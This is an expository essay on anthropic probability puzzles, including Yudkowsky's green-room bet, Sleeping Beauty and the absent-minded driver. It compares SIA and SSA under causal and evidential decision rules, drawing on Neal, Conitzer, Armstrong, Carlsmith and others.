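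If the voters are all in the same position, and their shares have to add up to the one result they produce together, each share must be 1/n, so the shares aren't arbitrary. One commenter made them literal by having the experimenter split the donation among the deciders, who then pass it on to the charity. The $110 and $140 are then the amounts a decider should expect to receive and pass on. The random pick also gives the fractions a meaning, since 1/18 and 1/2 become a voter's actual chances of deciding the outcome. Even a causal decision theorist, who holds everyone else's answers fixed, would refuse in that game.

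But the original game requires a unanimous yes from everyone with a green marble, not the answer of one person picked at random, so any of them can block the bet. A better test of the corrections is a case where the others' answers are already settled. Suppose Alice knows that the other nineteen will say yes whenever they draw green. If she does too, the group loses $20 a round on average. If she always says no, she cancels the bet in 45% of rounds where it would have won $12 and in only 5% where it would have lost $52. In the remaining rounds she has a red marble and can't stop the bet, which wins in 5% of all rounds and loses in 45%. The average is then 0.05 × $12 − 0.45 × $52 = −$22.80, which is worse than −$20, so even by the advance calculation she should say yes.

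Divided responsibility gives the wrong answer here because it still values her yes at −$2. It misjudges what a single vote does unless the voters are bound to answer alike. The random pick has the same limit, since it can stand in for the unanimous vote only if everyone would have given the same answer. Treating the group as the decider gives the group good advice, but it doesn't tell a member what to do if the group has ignored that advice. It is also the closest of these approaches to repeating the advance calculation. A real group that pooled its marbles would know for certain which bucket it had, so advising a "group" that knows only that somebody drew green amounts to making a plan before the draw.

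The statistician Radford Neal (2023), in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, starts from cases like Alice's. Neal keeps the 90% and objects to the assumption that one person's vote settles everyone's. Someone with a green marble can make sure that the bet is off but can't make sure that it is on. If each of the other green-marble holders independently says yes with probability p, the expected return from saying yes is

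0.9 × $12 × p¹⁷ − 0.1 × $52 × p

because a yes needs seventeen others to agree if the bucket is mostly green and only one if it is mostly red. When the others stick to the agreed refusal, p is 0, and yes and no are both worth nothing. Saying yes is better only if p is above about 0.955. A person who trusts the agreement therefore has no reason to break it, and the inconsistency is gone without any change to the credence.

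Neal adds that someone who found a way to force everyone to take the bet should use it, and would be right to expect a gain of $5.60. This holds if only one particular person has that power, because that person will have a green marble nine times as often when the bet is good. If everyone with a green marble had the power, the bet would go ahead in every round and the group would again lose $20 on average.

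Neal also shows that treating the voters as one mind can cost them money. If the payments are reversed, the group wins $3 for each red marble and loses $1 for each green one. The group expects $20 if everyone with a green marble says yes, but $21.09 if each of them says yes with a probability of about 0.955. Two people will usually still both say yes, while eighteen often won't all do so, which cancels many of the losing bets. Neal concedes that, disappointingly, a player who expects the others to follow this plan is indifferent between following it and not, so the theory gives that player no reason to prefer the best plan.

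Neal was answering the LessWrong user Ape in the coat, whose *Anthropical Paradoxes are Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (2023) had revived discussion of the puzzle. Ape in the coat replied that Neal was addressing a different and more convenient problem, since nothing in the original says that people vote independently. The fuller question was what they should do, and whether to calculate it using a probability of 50% or 90%. Ape in the coat also objected that Yudkowsky's optional $50 penalty for conflicting answers would spoil the randomised plan. Neal responded that the penalty only strengthens the case for sticking to the agreed refusal.

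For twenty people who might vote differently, Neal's analysis seems right, though it depends on the agreement. If everyone expects everyone else to say yes, then p is 1, saying yes is each person's best choice, and they lose $20 a round. The analysis is less useful for Yudkowsky's copies, who reason identically and so can't treat one another's votes as independent. Neal dismisses that case. A deterministic program would give the same output every time it ran on the same input, but there is rarely a reason to run one twice, and Neal thinks we can learn almost nothing about people from such examples.

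### Whether the marble game is anthropic

One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that its argument applied only to voting on an updated probability when there is a selection effect, which can happen with any evidence, including marbles. The reader concluded that the argument had little to do with SIA, which concerns whether to update on one's own existence at all. The reply was that the argument applies wherever different hypotheses all predict observers who can't tell themselves apart from you, and that this covers the most interesting anthropic problems. The reader thought this was far too broad, because nearly all reasoning about probability involves such observers somewhere, so the argument would rule out most learning from evidence.

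The objector has the better case on SIA. An agent that rejects SIA can still reach 90% using SSA, so the puzzle can't refute either rule by itself.

With the marbles, a player is a particular person before the random draw, so 18/20 is the chance that this person gets a green marble. Nobody assigns a copy to a room in that way, so the copy's 18/20 still needs an anthropic assumption. Someone could consistently accept 90% for marbles and reject it for rooms, but they would need an argument other than the betting conflict, which arises in both cases.

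A commenter on cousin_it's problem took the opposite view and called it anthropic, even though it was presented as non-anthropic. The commenter argued that these puzzles are confusing because a decision procedure has to work out where else, among the possibilities it can't exclude, other procedures are making choices correlated with its own, not because of consciousness or the fact that one exists. The commenter predicted that if all the deciders are sure to answer alike, the problem will be no easier than one in which they are copies of the same person.

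Neal's result supports part of this, since the conflict disappears when the votes are independent. But the correlation between votes affects what a vote is worth, not how likely the bucket is to be mostly green. Calling the marble game anthropic because of that correlation makes the word describe a kind of decision, whereas Yudkowsky proposed giving up a kind of belief. In the discussion around *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?*, a later LessWrong post by dadadarren, one participant asks why the label should matter at all. If two problems deserve different treatment, the reason should be expressible in probability theory.

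### One person's probability and the group's

Ape in the coat thinks the label "anthropic" has misled people. On this view, the room and marble versions are the same problem with the same answer, and the paradox comes from confusing two events. "I see green" might not have happened, and it raises the probability of the mostly green bucket to 90%. "Someone sees green" was bound to happen, so it leaves the probability at 50%. The bet depends on whoever has a green marble, so the calculation should use 50%.

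dadadarren (2024), in *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox*, arrives at the same pair of numbers and explains them differently. The plan that the players make together is a single decision, made as an outsider would make it, and an outsider has no use for the word "I". From there, the news is only that some participant has a green marble. A player who is deciding alone takes the others' choices as given and should use 90%. The paradox appears when someone takes the 90% from the player's point of view and uses it to rewrite the group's plan.

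Dadadarren objects that Ape in the coat makes probability depend on which bets are on offer, and says a person should instead start from the correct probability and work out which bets to take. Ape in the coat replies that both probabilities exist before anyone proposes a bet, and the bet only determines which one is relevant. When asked for a personal credence after drawing green, Ape in the coat says 90%, so the two disagree little about the numbers.

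The harder question for both is when to use each perspective. A commenter who accepted dadadarren's warning against mixing perspectives still saw no method for choosing the right one. Dadadarren answers that it depends on whether the players are still committed to their plan. If they have stopped coordinating, each might say yes because they expect the others to, and they would all lose money even though they predicted each other correctly. Dadadarren doesn't consider this inconsistent, since people who act separately often do worse than people who cooperate. But Yudkowsky's copies all want the same total, so a copy in a green room can't tell from its goals whether it is still coordinating.

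A single credence of 90% is also enough for a case from Ape in the coat that seems to need both probabilities at once. Alongside the collective bet, each person privately guesses how the coin landed, and wins $10 if they are right or loses $10 if they are wrong. Someone with a green marble should guess that the bucket is mostly green but refuse the collective bet, which looks like updating for one choice and not for the other. A person who uses 90% for both will make the same choices if they take full responsibility for the private guess and only a share of the responsibility for the joint result, because they will value the guess at +$8 and the collective bet at −$2.

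## Sleeping Beauty and what bets can show about probability

Philosophers had been arguing for years about Sleeping Beauty, another puzzle in which bets and credences seem not to match. In it, researchers put a volunteer called Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. She knows the procedure but can't tell one waking from another. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

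Adam Elga's 2000 paper on the puzzle argued for 1/3, and David Lewis defended 1/2 in a 2001 reply. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz 2025) quotes Elga's short argument for each answer. Halfers say that Beauty's credence was 1/2 on Sunday and that she has learned nothing since, because she always knew she would wake. Thirders imagine repeating the experiment 100 times. Beauty would wake about 50 times after heads and 100 times after tails, so only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

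Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, stresses that halfing and thirding are methods and don't always give 1/2 and 1/3. A thirder weights each outcome by its prior probability and by the number of wakings at which Beauty would have her present evidence. A halfer, on the usual reading, discards the outcomes her evidence rules out and keeps the rest in their original proportions. In the green rooms, thirding gives 90% for heads and halfing gives 50%. Thirding and halfing correspond more loosely to SIA and SSA. In Sleeping Beauty, SIA gives 1/3, and SSA gives 1/2 if the reference class contains all her wakings. In the green rooms, SSA gives 50% only with the narrowest reference class.

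If we use bets to choose between the answers, the result depends on how often the bets pay. Suppose Beauty can buy a ticket worth $1 if the coin landed tails. If the researchers sell her one each time she wakes, she will buy about 150 tickets in 100 experiments, and about 100 of them will pay out. She breaks even at about 67 cents a ticket, as a thirder would expect. If they sell her only one ticket per experiment, however often she wakes and agrees to buy it, about 50 in 100 will pay out, so she breaks even at 50 cents, as a halfer would expect.

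The green-room puzzle has the same two forms. Individual bets, which pay each copy separately, favour 90%, while a collective bet with one joint payoff favours 50%.

### Four pairings of credence and decision rule

Even with the form of the bet fixed, a credence alone doesn't determine a choice. A causal reasoner holds the other copies' answers fixed, while an evidential reasoner expects them to match its own. In the individual bets below, each green-room copy that says yes wins 1 on heads and loses L on tails. In the collective bet, all the green-room copies answer and the experimenter picks one answer at random. If that answer is yes, the group as a whole gains 1 on heads or loses L on tails. The copies all want the highest total, and they accept a bet only if L is below the value in the table.

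| | Individual bets | Collective bet |
|---|---|---|
| Advance plan | 9 | 1 |
| 90%, causal | 9 | 1 |
| 50%, evidential | 9 | 1 |
| 90%, evidential | 81 | 9 |
| 50%, causal | 1 | 1/9 |

With individual bets, someone planning in advance gives equal probability to 18 wins and 2 losses, and so accepts when L is below 9. A causal copy at 90% considers only its own bet, worth 0.9 − 0.1L, and reaches the same limit. So does an evidential copy at 50%, which counts everyone's bets and gets 0.5 × 18 − 0.5 × 2L. An evidential copy at 90% uses the 18 and the 2 twice, once in its credence and once in the payoffs. It gets 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 2L, so it accepts when L is below 81. A causal copy at 50% uses them in neither place, so it accepts only when L is below 1.

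In the collective bet, a causal copy also has to account for the chance that the experimenter picks its answer, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. With 90% credence in heads, it values saying yes at 0.9/18 − 0.1L/2, which is positive when L is below 1. With 50% credence, the value is positive only when L is below 1/9. Evidential copies expect all the copies to give the same answer, so they weigh the whole payoff by their credence.

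In both of Yudkowsky's bets, the loss L is between 1 and 9 when the gain is scaled to 1. His dollar version has a gain of $12 and a loss of $52, so L is about 4.3, and in the paperclip version L is 3. With a randomly picked answer, only the evidential copy at 90% would accept either bet, and its calculation produces his +$5.60.

The two pairings that match the advance plan do so because the correlation between copies is all or nothing. Suppose a copy isn't sure that the others will choose as it does, and counts each of their results at half the weight of its own. In the individual bets, it then weighs 9.5 wins against 1.5 losses. It accepts odds of up to about 6.3 to 1 at a credence of 50%, and up to 57 to 1 at 90%, so neither credence gives the plan's limit of 9 to 1. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* describes a similar case, in which people have the same evidence but may still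 decide differently. Refusing to update therefore doesn't always prevent conflicts with the plan, even for an evidential reasoner.

### Dutch books for Beauty

Christopher Hitchcock found a Dutch book against halfers in 2004, and Rachael Briggs found one against some thirders in 2010. In each, a bookmaker offers one bet on Sunday and another each time Beauty wakes. The table omits the small bonuses that make each bet look strictly worth taking.

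| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock: Sunday bet | −15 | +15 |
| Hitchcock: waking bets | +10 | −10 twice |
| Hitchcock: total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs: Sunday bet | +15 | −15 |
| Briggs: waking bets | −20 | +5 twice |
| Briggs: total | −5 | −5 |

A causal halfer sees Hitchcock's waking bet as an even chance of winning or losing 10, so the bonus is enough to make her accept. An evidential halfer refuses it. Conitzer, drawing on work by Arntzenius and by Draper and Pust, explains that this halfer expects to lose 20 on tails, since Beauty will accept on both days or on neither. An evidential thirder values Briggs's waking bet at 2/3 × 10 − 1/3 × 20, or zero, before the bonus, and so accepts it. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer would both refuse it.

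Briggs also gave a proof that causal thirders and evidential halfers are safe from Dutch books. If an outcome has prior probability P, N wakings and a payoff of X at each waking, both accept a bet when the sum of P × N × X over the outcomes is positive. The thirder includes the factor N in the credence, while the halfer includes it in the payoff. Conitzer points out that the proof assumes Beauty has the same information at every waking.

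Conitzer's own theorem drops that assumption for causal thirders. It covers additive games, in which the payoffs from separate choices add up and no choice affects how often Beauty wakes or what she knows later. A plan's expected value, calculated in advance, weights the payoff at each possible waking by the prior probability of the coin result that leads to it. A thirder's credence in being at a particular waking is proportional to that same probability, so a causal thirder who maximizes expected payoff at each waking also maximizes it overall.

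Evidential halfers have no such guarantee, because they may treat a choice in one situation as evidence about a choice in a similar one. In one of Conitzer's examples, a three-sided coin can land heads, tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes in a white room on heads, in a black room on tails, and once in each room on edge. Pressing Left pays 3 on heads or tails, and pressing Right pays 2 at each waking on edge. Before the toss, always pressing Left has an expected payoff of 2, and always pressing Right has one of 4/3. But when a halfer wakes in the white room, she gives heads and edge a probability of 1/2 each. If she expects to press the same button in the black room, she values Right at 1/2 × 4 = 2 and Left at only 1/2 × 3 = 1.5. Her calculation leaves out the tails outcome, where Left would have paid in the black room.

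This gives thirding an advantage only for someone who accepts causal decision theory. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) grants that Hitchcock's bets exploit a halfer who uses causal decision theory, but defends 1/2 by arguing that the theory is unsuitable for the problem.

Abramowitz objects to a different assumption, that Beauty should maximise the expected value of her bets. Someone who stakes everything on each favourable bet will eventually lose everything. Abramowitz's Beauty instead bets a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds at each waking, and aims for the fastest long-run growth. Before the experiment, she maximises

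½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b)

and a thirder at each waking maximises

⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b)

The second formula is two thirds of the first, so both are highest at b = 1/3. Abramowitz proves that a thirder who accepts only bets that increase expected growth is safe from Dutch books, while a halfer is not.

However, that halfer judges each waking's bet separately. A halfer who counted both wakings on tails would use ½ log(1 − b) + ½ × 2 log(1 + b), the same formula used in advance. A thirder who did the same would overbet, staking 3/5 of her wealth. So how much she bets still depends on her decision rule when the goal is growth instead of expected value.

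### When one choice affects the value of another

The table's causal rows give definite answers because a randomly picked copy's answer decides the collective bet. Neal's analysis showed that, under Yudkowsky's original rule, saying yes is worthwhile only if the others are likely to say yes too. Copies who follow causal decision theory and have a credence of 90% can therefore settle on everyone saying yes or everyone saying no, and their credence doesn't determine which.

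Beauty can fail to coordinate her choices even when nobody disputes the probabilities. In Conitzer's Three Awakenings, which involves no coin, she wakes on three days, forgetting each time, and presses Left or Right. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two choices match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her total from $200 to $300. If both are Right, pressing Right now raises her total from nothing to $100. A Beauty who follows causal decision theory therefore presses Right every time and gets $100, although pressing Left every time would have given her $200.

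Conitzer then adds a coin that lands heads 99% of the time. On heads, the same game follows, and on tails, Beauty gets $100 each time she presses Left. A Beauty who mistakenly thought tails was 99% likely would press Left and earn more on average than one with the right credence, but that would be luck and wouldn't show that her credence was correct. A bad result in a coordinated bet like Yudkowsky's is therefore weak evidence against the 90% probability.

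The literature on this goes back at least to Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein's 1997 work on decisions with imperfect recall. Battigalli (1997) summarises one of their points: the best advance plan may not be time consistent, even if preferences never change. In their example, an absent-minded driver is on a road with two identical exits and can't tell which one is ahead. Suppose leaving at the first is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and passing both is worth 1. If the driver can't randomise, the best plan is to keep going, for a value of 1. But a driver who follows this plan and reaches an exit thinks it equally likely to be either one. Leaving then looks worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.

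Randomising removes this conflict for a causal thirder. The best plan is to continue with probability 2/3 at each exit, which has an expected payoff of 4/3 in advance. A thirder following this plan has credence 3/5 in being at the first exit, and calculates that leaving and continuing each have an expected payoff of 1.6. Since the two are equal, the driver has no reason to abandon the plan, but no positive reason to follow it either.

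Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) analyse such cases in general in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*. They pair causal reasoning with a generalised form of thirding, and evidential reasoning with a generalised form of halfing. The best advance plan is stable under both pairings, meaning that an agent following it never sees a gain from switching. But a stable plan need not be the best one. Suppose leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0 and passing both is worth 2. The best plan is to pass both exits. Yet a causal driver who expects to leave at every exit will stay with that plan, because passing the first exit would then mean leaving at the second and getting 0 instead of 1.

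In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far changing causal reasoners' anthropic beliefs could lead them to follow the plan that is best in advance. They start from Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor simulates the agent to make its prediction, an agent that might be in the simulation has a causal reason to take only the closed box, because its choice in the simulation determines whether the money goes in.

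### Armstrong's anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017) avoids choosing between credences. In this theory, an agent uses the probabilities that an outsider would assign, works out which linked decisions the copies could make, and chooses the one that best serves its values. Armstrong describes the theory as an anthropic version of UDT.

In his version of Sleeping Beauty, she can buy a ticket at each waking that pays £1 if the coin landed tails, and the most she should pay depends on what she cares about. If she wants to maximise the total profit, her expected profit at price x is ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x, so she should pay up to 2/3. If she cares about the average profit per copy, the expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x, and the limit is 1/2. If she averages over other people as well, the limit rises towards 2/3 as the population grows. This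 resembles a known problem with SSA, where enlarging the reference class changes the probability.

A selfish bettor's limit depends on whom she counts as herself. Suppose a machine can create two otherwise identical people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. It creates both if a coin lands tails and one of them, chosen at random, if it lands heads. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she is indifferent to what happens in the heads world where only Snow White exists, and her limit is 2/3. If she also identifies with whoever has her psychology in that world, her limit falls to 1/2.

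Armstrong uses what he calls self-confirming linkings to extend this to agents who aren't identical. A linking restricts the combinations of decisions agents can make, for example by requiring them to answer alike. It is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make it true. An agent following anthropic decision theory adopts such a linking with any other agent that would do the same. In the green rooms, the copies can link their answers and use a probability of 50%, so they refuse Yudkowsky's bet and accept individual bets when L is below 9.

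Armstrong has also shown that agents using SIA and SSA can make the same decisions while calculating different probabilities, depending partly on how much responsibility they take for a joint result. An agent using SIA with divided responsibility makes the same choices as one using SSA with total responsibility. Suppose a joint bet in Sleeping Beauty gains 1 on tails and loses L on heads. With SIA, Beauty has 2/3 credence in tails but takes half the responsibility for the gain, so the bet is worth 2/3 × 1/2 − L/3. With SSA, she has 1/2 credence in tails and takes full responsibility, so it is worth 1/2 − L/2. Both values are positive when L is below 1. In the green rooms, the equivalence holds only if SSA's reference class contains just the green-room copies, since a class of all twenty gives 90% and would count the number of green-room copies twice.

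### Whether credences answer to anything but bets

Dutch books are a standard argument for credences that obey the laws of probability. Armstrong thinks their failure to separate SIA from SSA is one of the strongest signs that probability is the wrong tool for these cases. The researcher Paul Christiano reaches a related conclusion for evidential agents. In an example that DiGiovanni discusses, a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that a mathematical statement is true. The agent had given the statement a 50% probability, so it seems the agent should now bet at 99%.

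But suppose many copies of the agent use such calculators and care about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of them see this report, and if it is false, only 1% do. An evidential copy that has already updated to odds of 99 to 1 multiplies them by another 99 when it counts the other copies making the same bet. It will risk $1,000 to win $1, although this policy loses money on average when judged in advance. The same squaring turned 9 into 81 in the green rooms. Christiano concludes that an evidential agent should not update before calculating expected utility. On this view, a credence, in the sense of betting odds, is an output of the calculation, not an input.

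The discussion of the LessWrong post that keeps green-room copies at 50% on heads shows how hard it is to keep bets out of the question of probability. A commenter asked whether a copy should accept an individual bet that wins 1 on heads and loses 3 on tails. It seems that a copy at 50% should refuse, yet before the coin is flipped one would want every green-room copy to accept. The post's defender first took this for Yudkowsky's collective bet, where a copy at 50% has no conflict with the plan made beforehand. Once the difference was clear, the defender replied that a copy who cares about all the copies would accept. Such a copy stays at 50%, but it counts 18 wins of 1 on heads and 2 losses of 3 on tails, for an expected total of +6.

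The commenter found it strange that altruism should matter to a purely local bet, and asked what 50% could mean if not the odds at which someone would take one. A copy that cares only about itself would refuse the bet, since it values it at 0.5 − 1.5 = −1. The defender at first saw no inconsistency, because the earlier agent and the copy were different agents with different goals. But if the original person goes into one of the twenty rooms at random, alongside nineteen copies, the bet is worth 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.1 × 3 = +0.30 to that person beforehand. After seeing green, the same person will refuse it if their probability stays at 50%. The defender conceded this. Someone could still avoid the inconsistency by updating in this case but not in Yudkowsky's version, since randomly assigning the original person to a room works like drawing a marble.

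DiGiovanni rejects the demand that credences be justified by the bets they lead to. Whether a credence of 90% leads to bad bets depends on whether the agent follows causal or evidential decision theory and on how much it cares about its copies. If the agent must choose its credence to avoid bad bets, then becoming less altruistic, or less sure of evidential decision theory, would change how likely it should think heads is. DiGiovanni can think of no other subject where beliefs about the world should depend on one's values. He also asks whether someone who made only one decision in their whole life, with no chance of a Dutch book, would have no reason to prefer one belief to another.

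Evidential thirders have to accept some strange choices. In a case raised in response to DiGiovanni's view, an agent can give $10 to charity or spend it on a ticket with a 1% chance of winning $100 for the charity. If the ticket wins, the agent plans to make 1,000 copies of itself in its present state of mind. There would be 1,001 agents in its position after a win and one after a loss. Under SIA, an agent that follows the plan should be 91% confident of having won, so the ticket looks worth $91, although an ordinary calculation makes it worth $1. If belief is separated from action, as DiGiovanni proposes, 91% can be accepted as a credence, but buying the ticket seems no more sensible.

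Joe Carlsmith also separates what to believe from how to bet. A halfer who cares about both wakings can demand better odds on heads because they would lose twice on tails, and still expect to see heads half the time on leaving the room. Similarly, someone who wants to take only one box in a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes should just take it, without first trying to believe that the boxes are opaque. Carlsmith (2021), in *SIA > SSA, part 4*, accepts that SIA sometimes conflicts with advance plans. He suggests that anyone troubled by this could adopt an updateless decision theory and keep their views on evidence. One reader objected that if SIA gives credences that evidential agents would be silly to bet with, then evidential reasoning must already be part of what makes SIA plausible. Carlsmith replied that many of the arguments for SIA don't depend on evidential decision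 theory.

To avoid these complications, Conitzer proposed a Beauty who cares only about the present moment and gets her reward, such as chocolate, immediately. She has no reason to think about her other wakings, so her choices should reveal her credence. But they can't show which credence is right, because she doesn't care whether her choices add up to a good result overall. Conitzer concludes that we may learn little more from such a restricted case than from the original question.

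Carlsmith's case for 1/3 relies on a comparison that involves no bets. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but ring a bell on Tuesday if it landed heads. Before she knows whether the bell will ring, she should give each of the four combinations of day and result a credence of 1/4. If she then hears no bell, she can rule out Tuesday after heads, and her credence in each of the other three should rise to 1/3. A halfer who accepts this has to explain why Beauty should believe something different when the researchers let her sleep through that Tuesday instead of waking her and ringing a bell.
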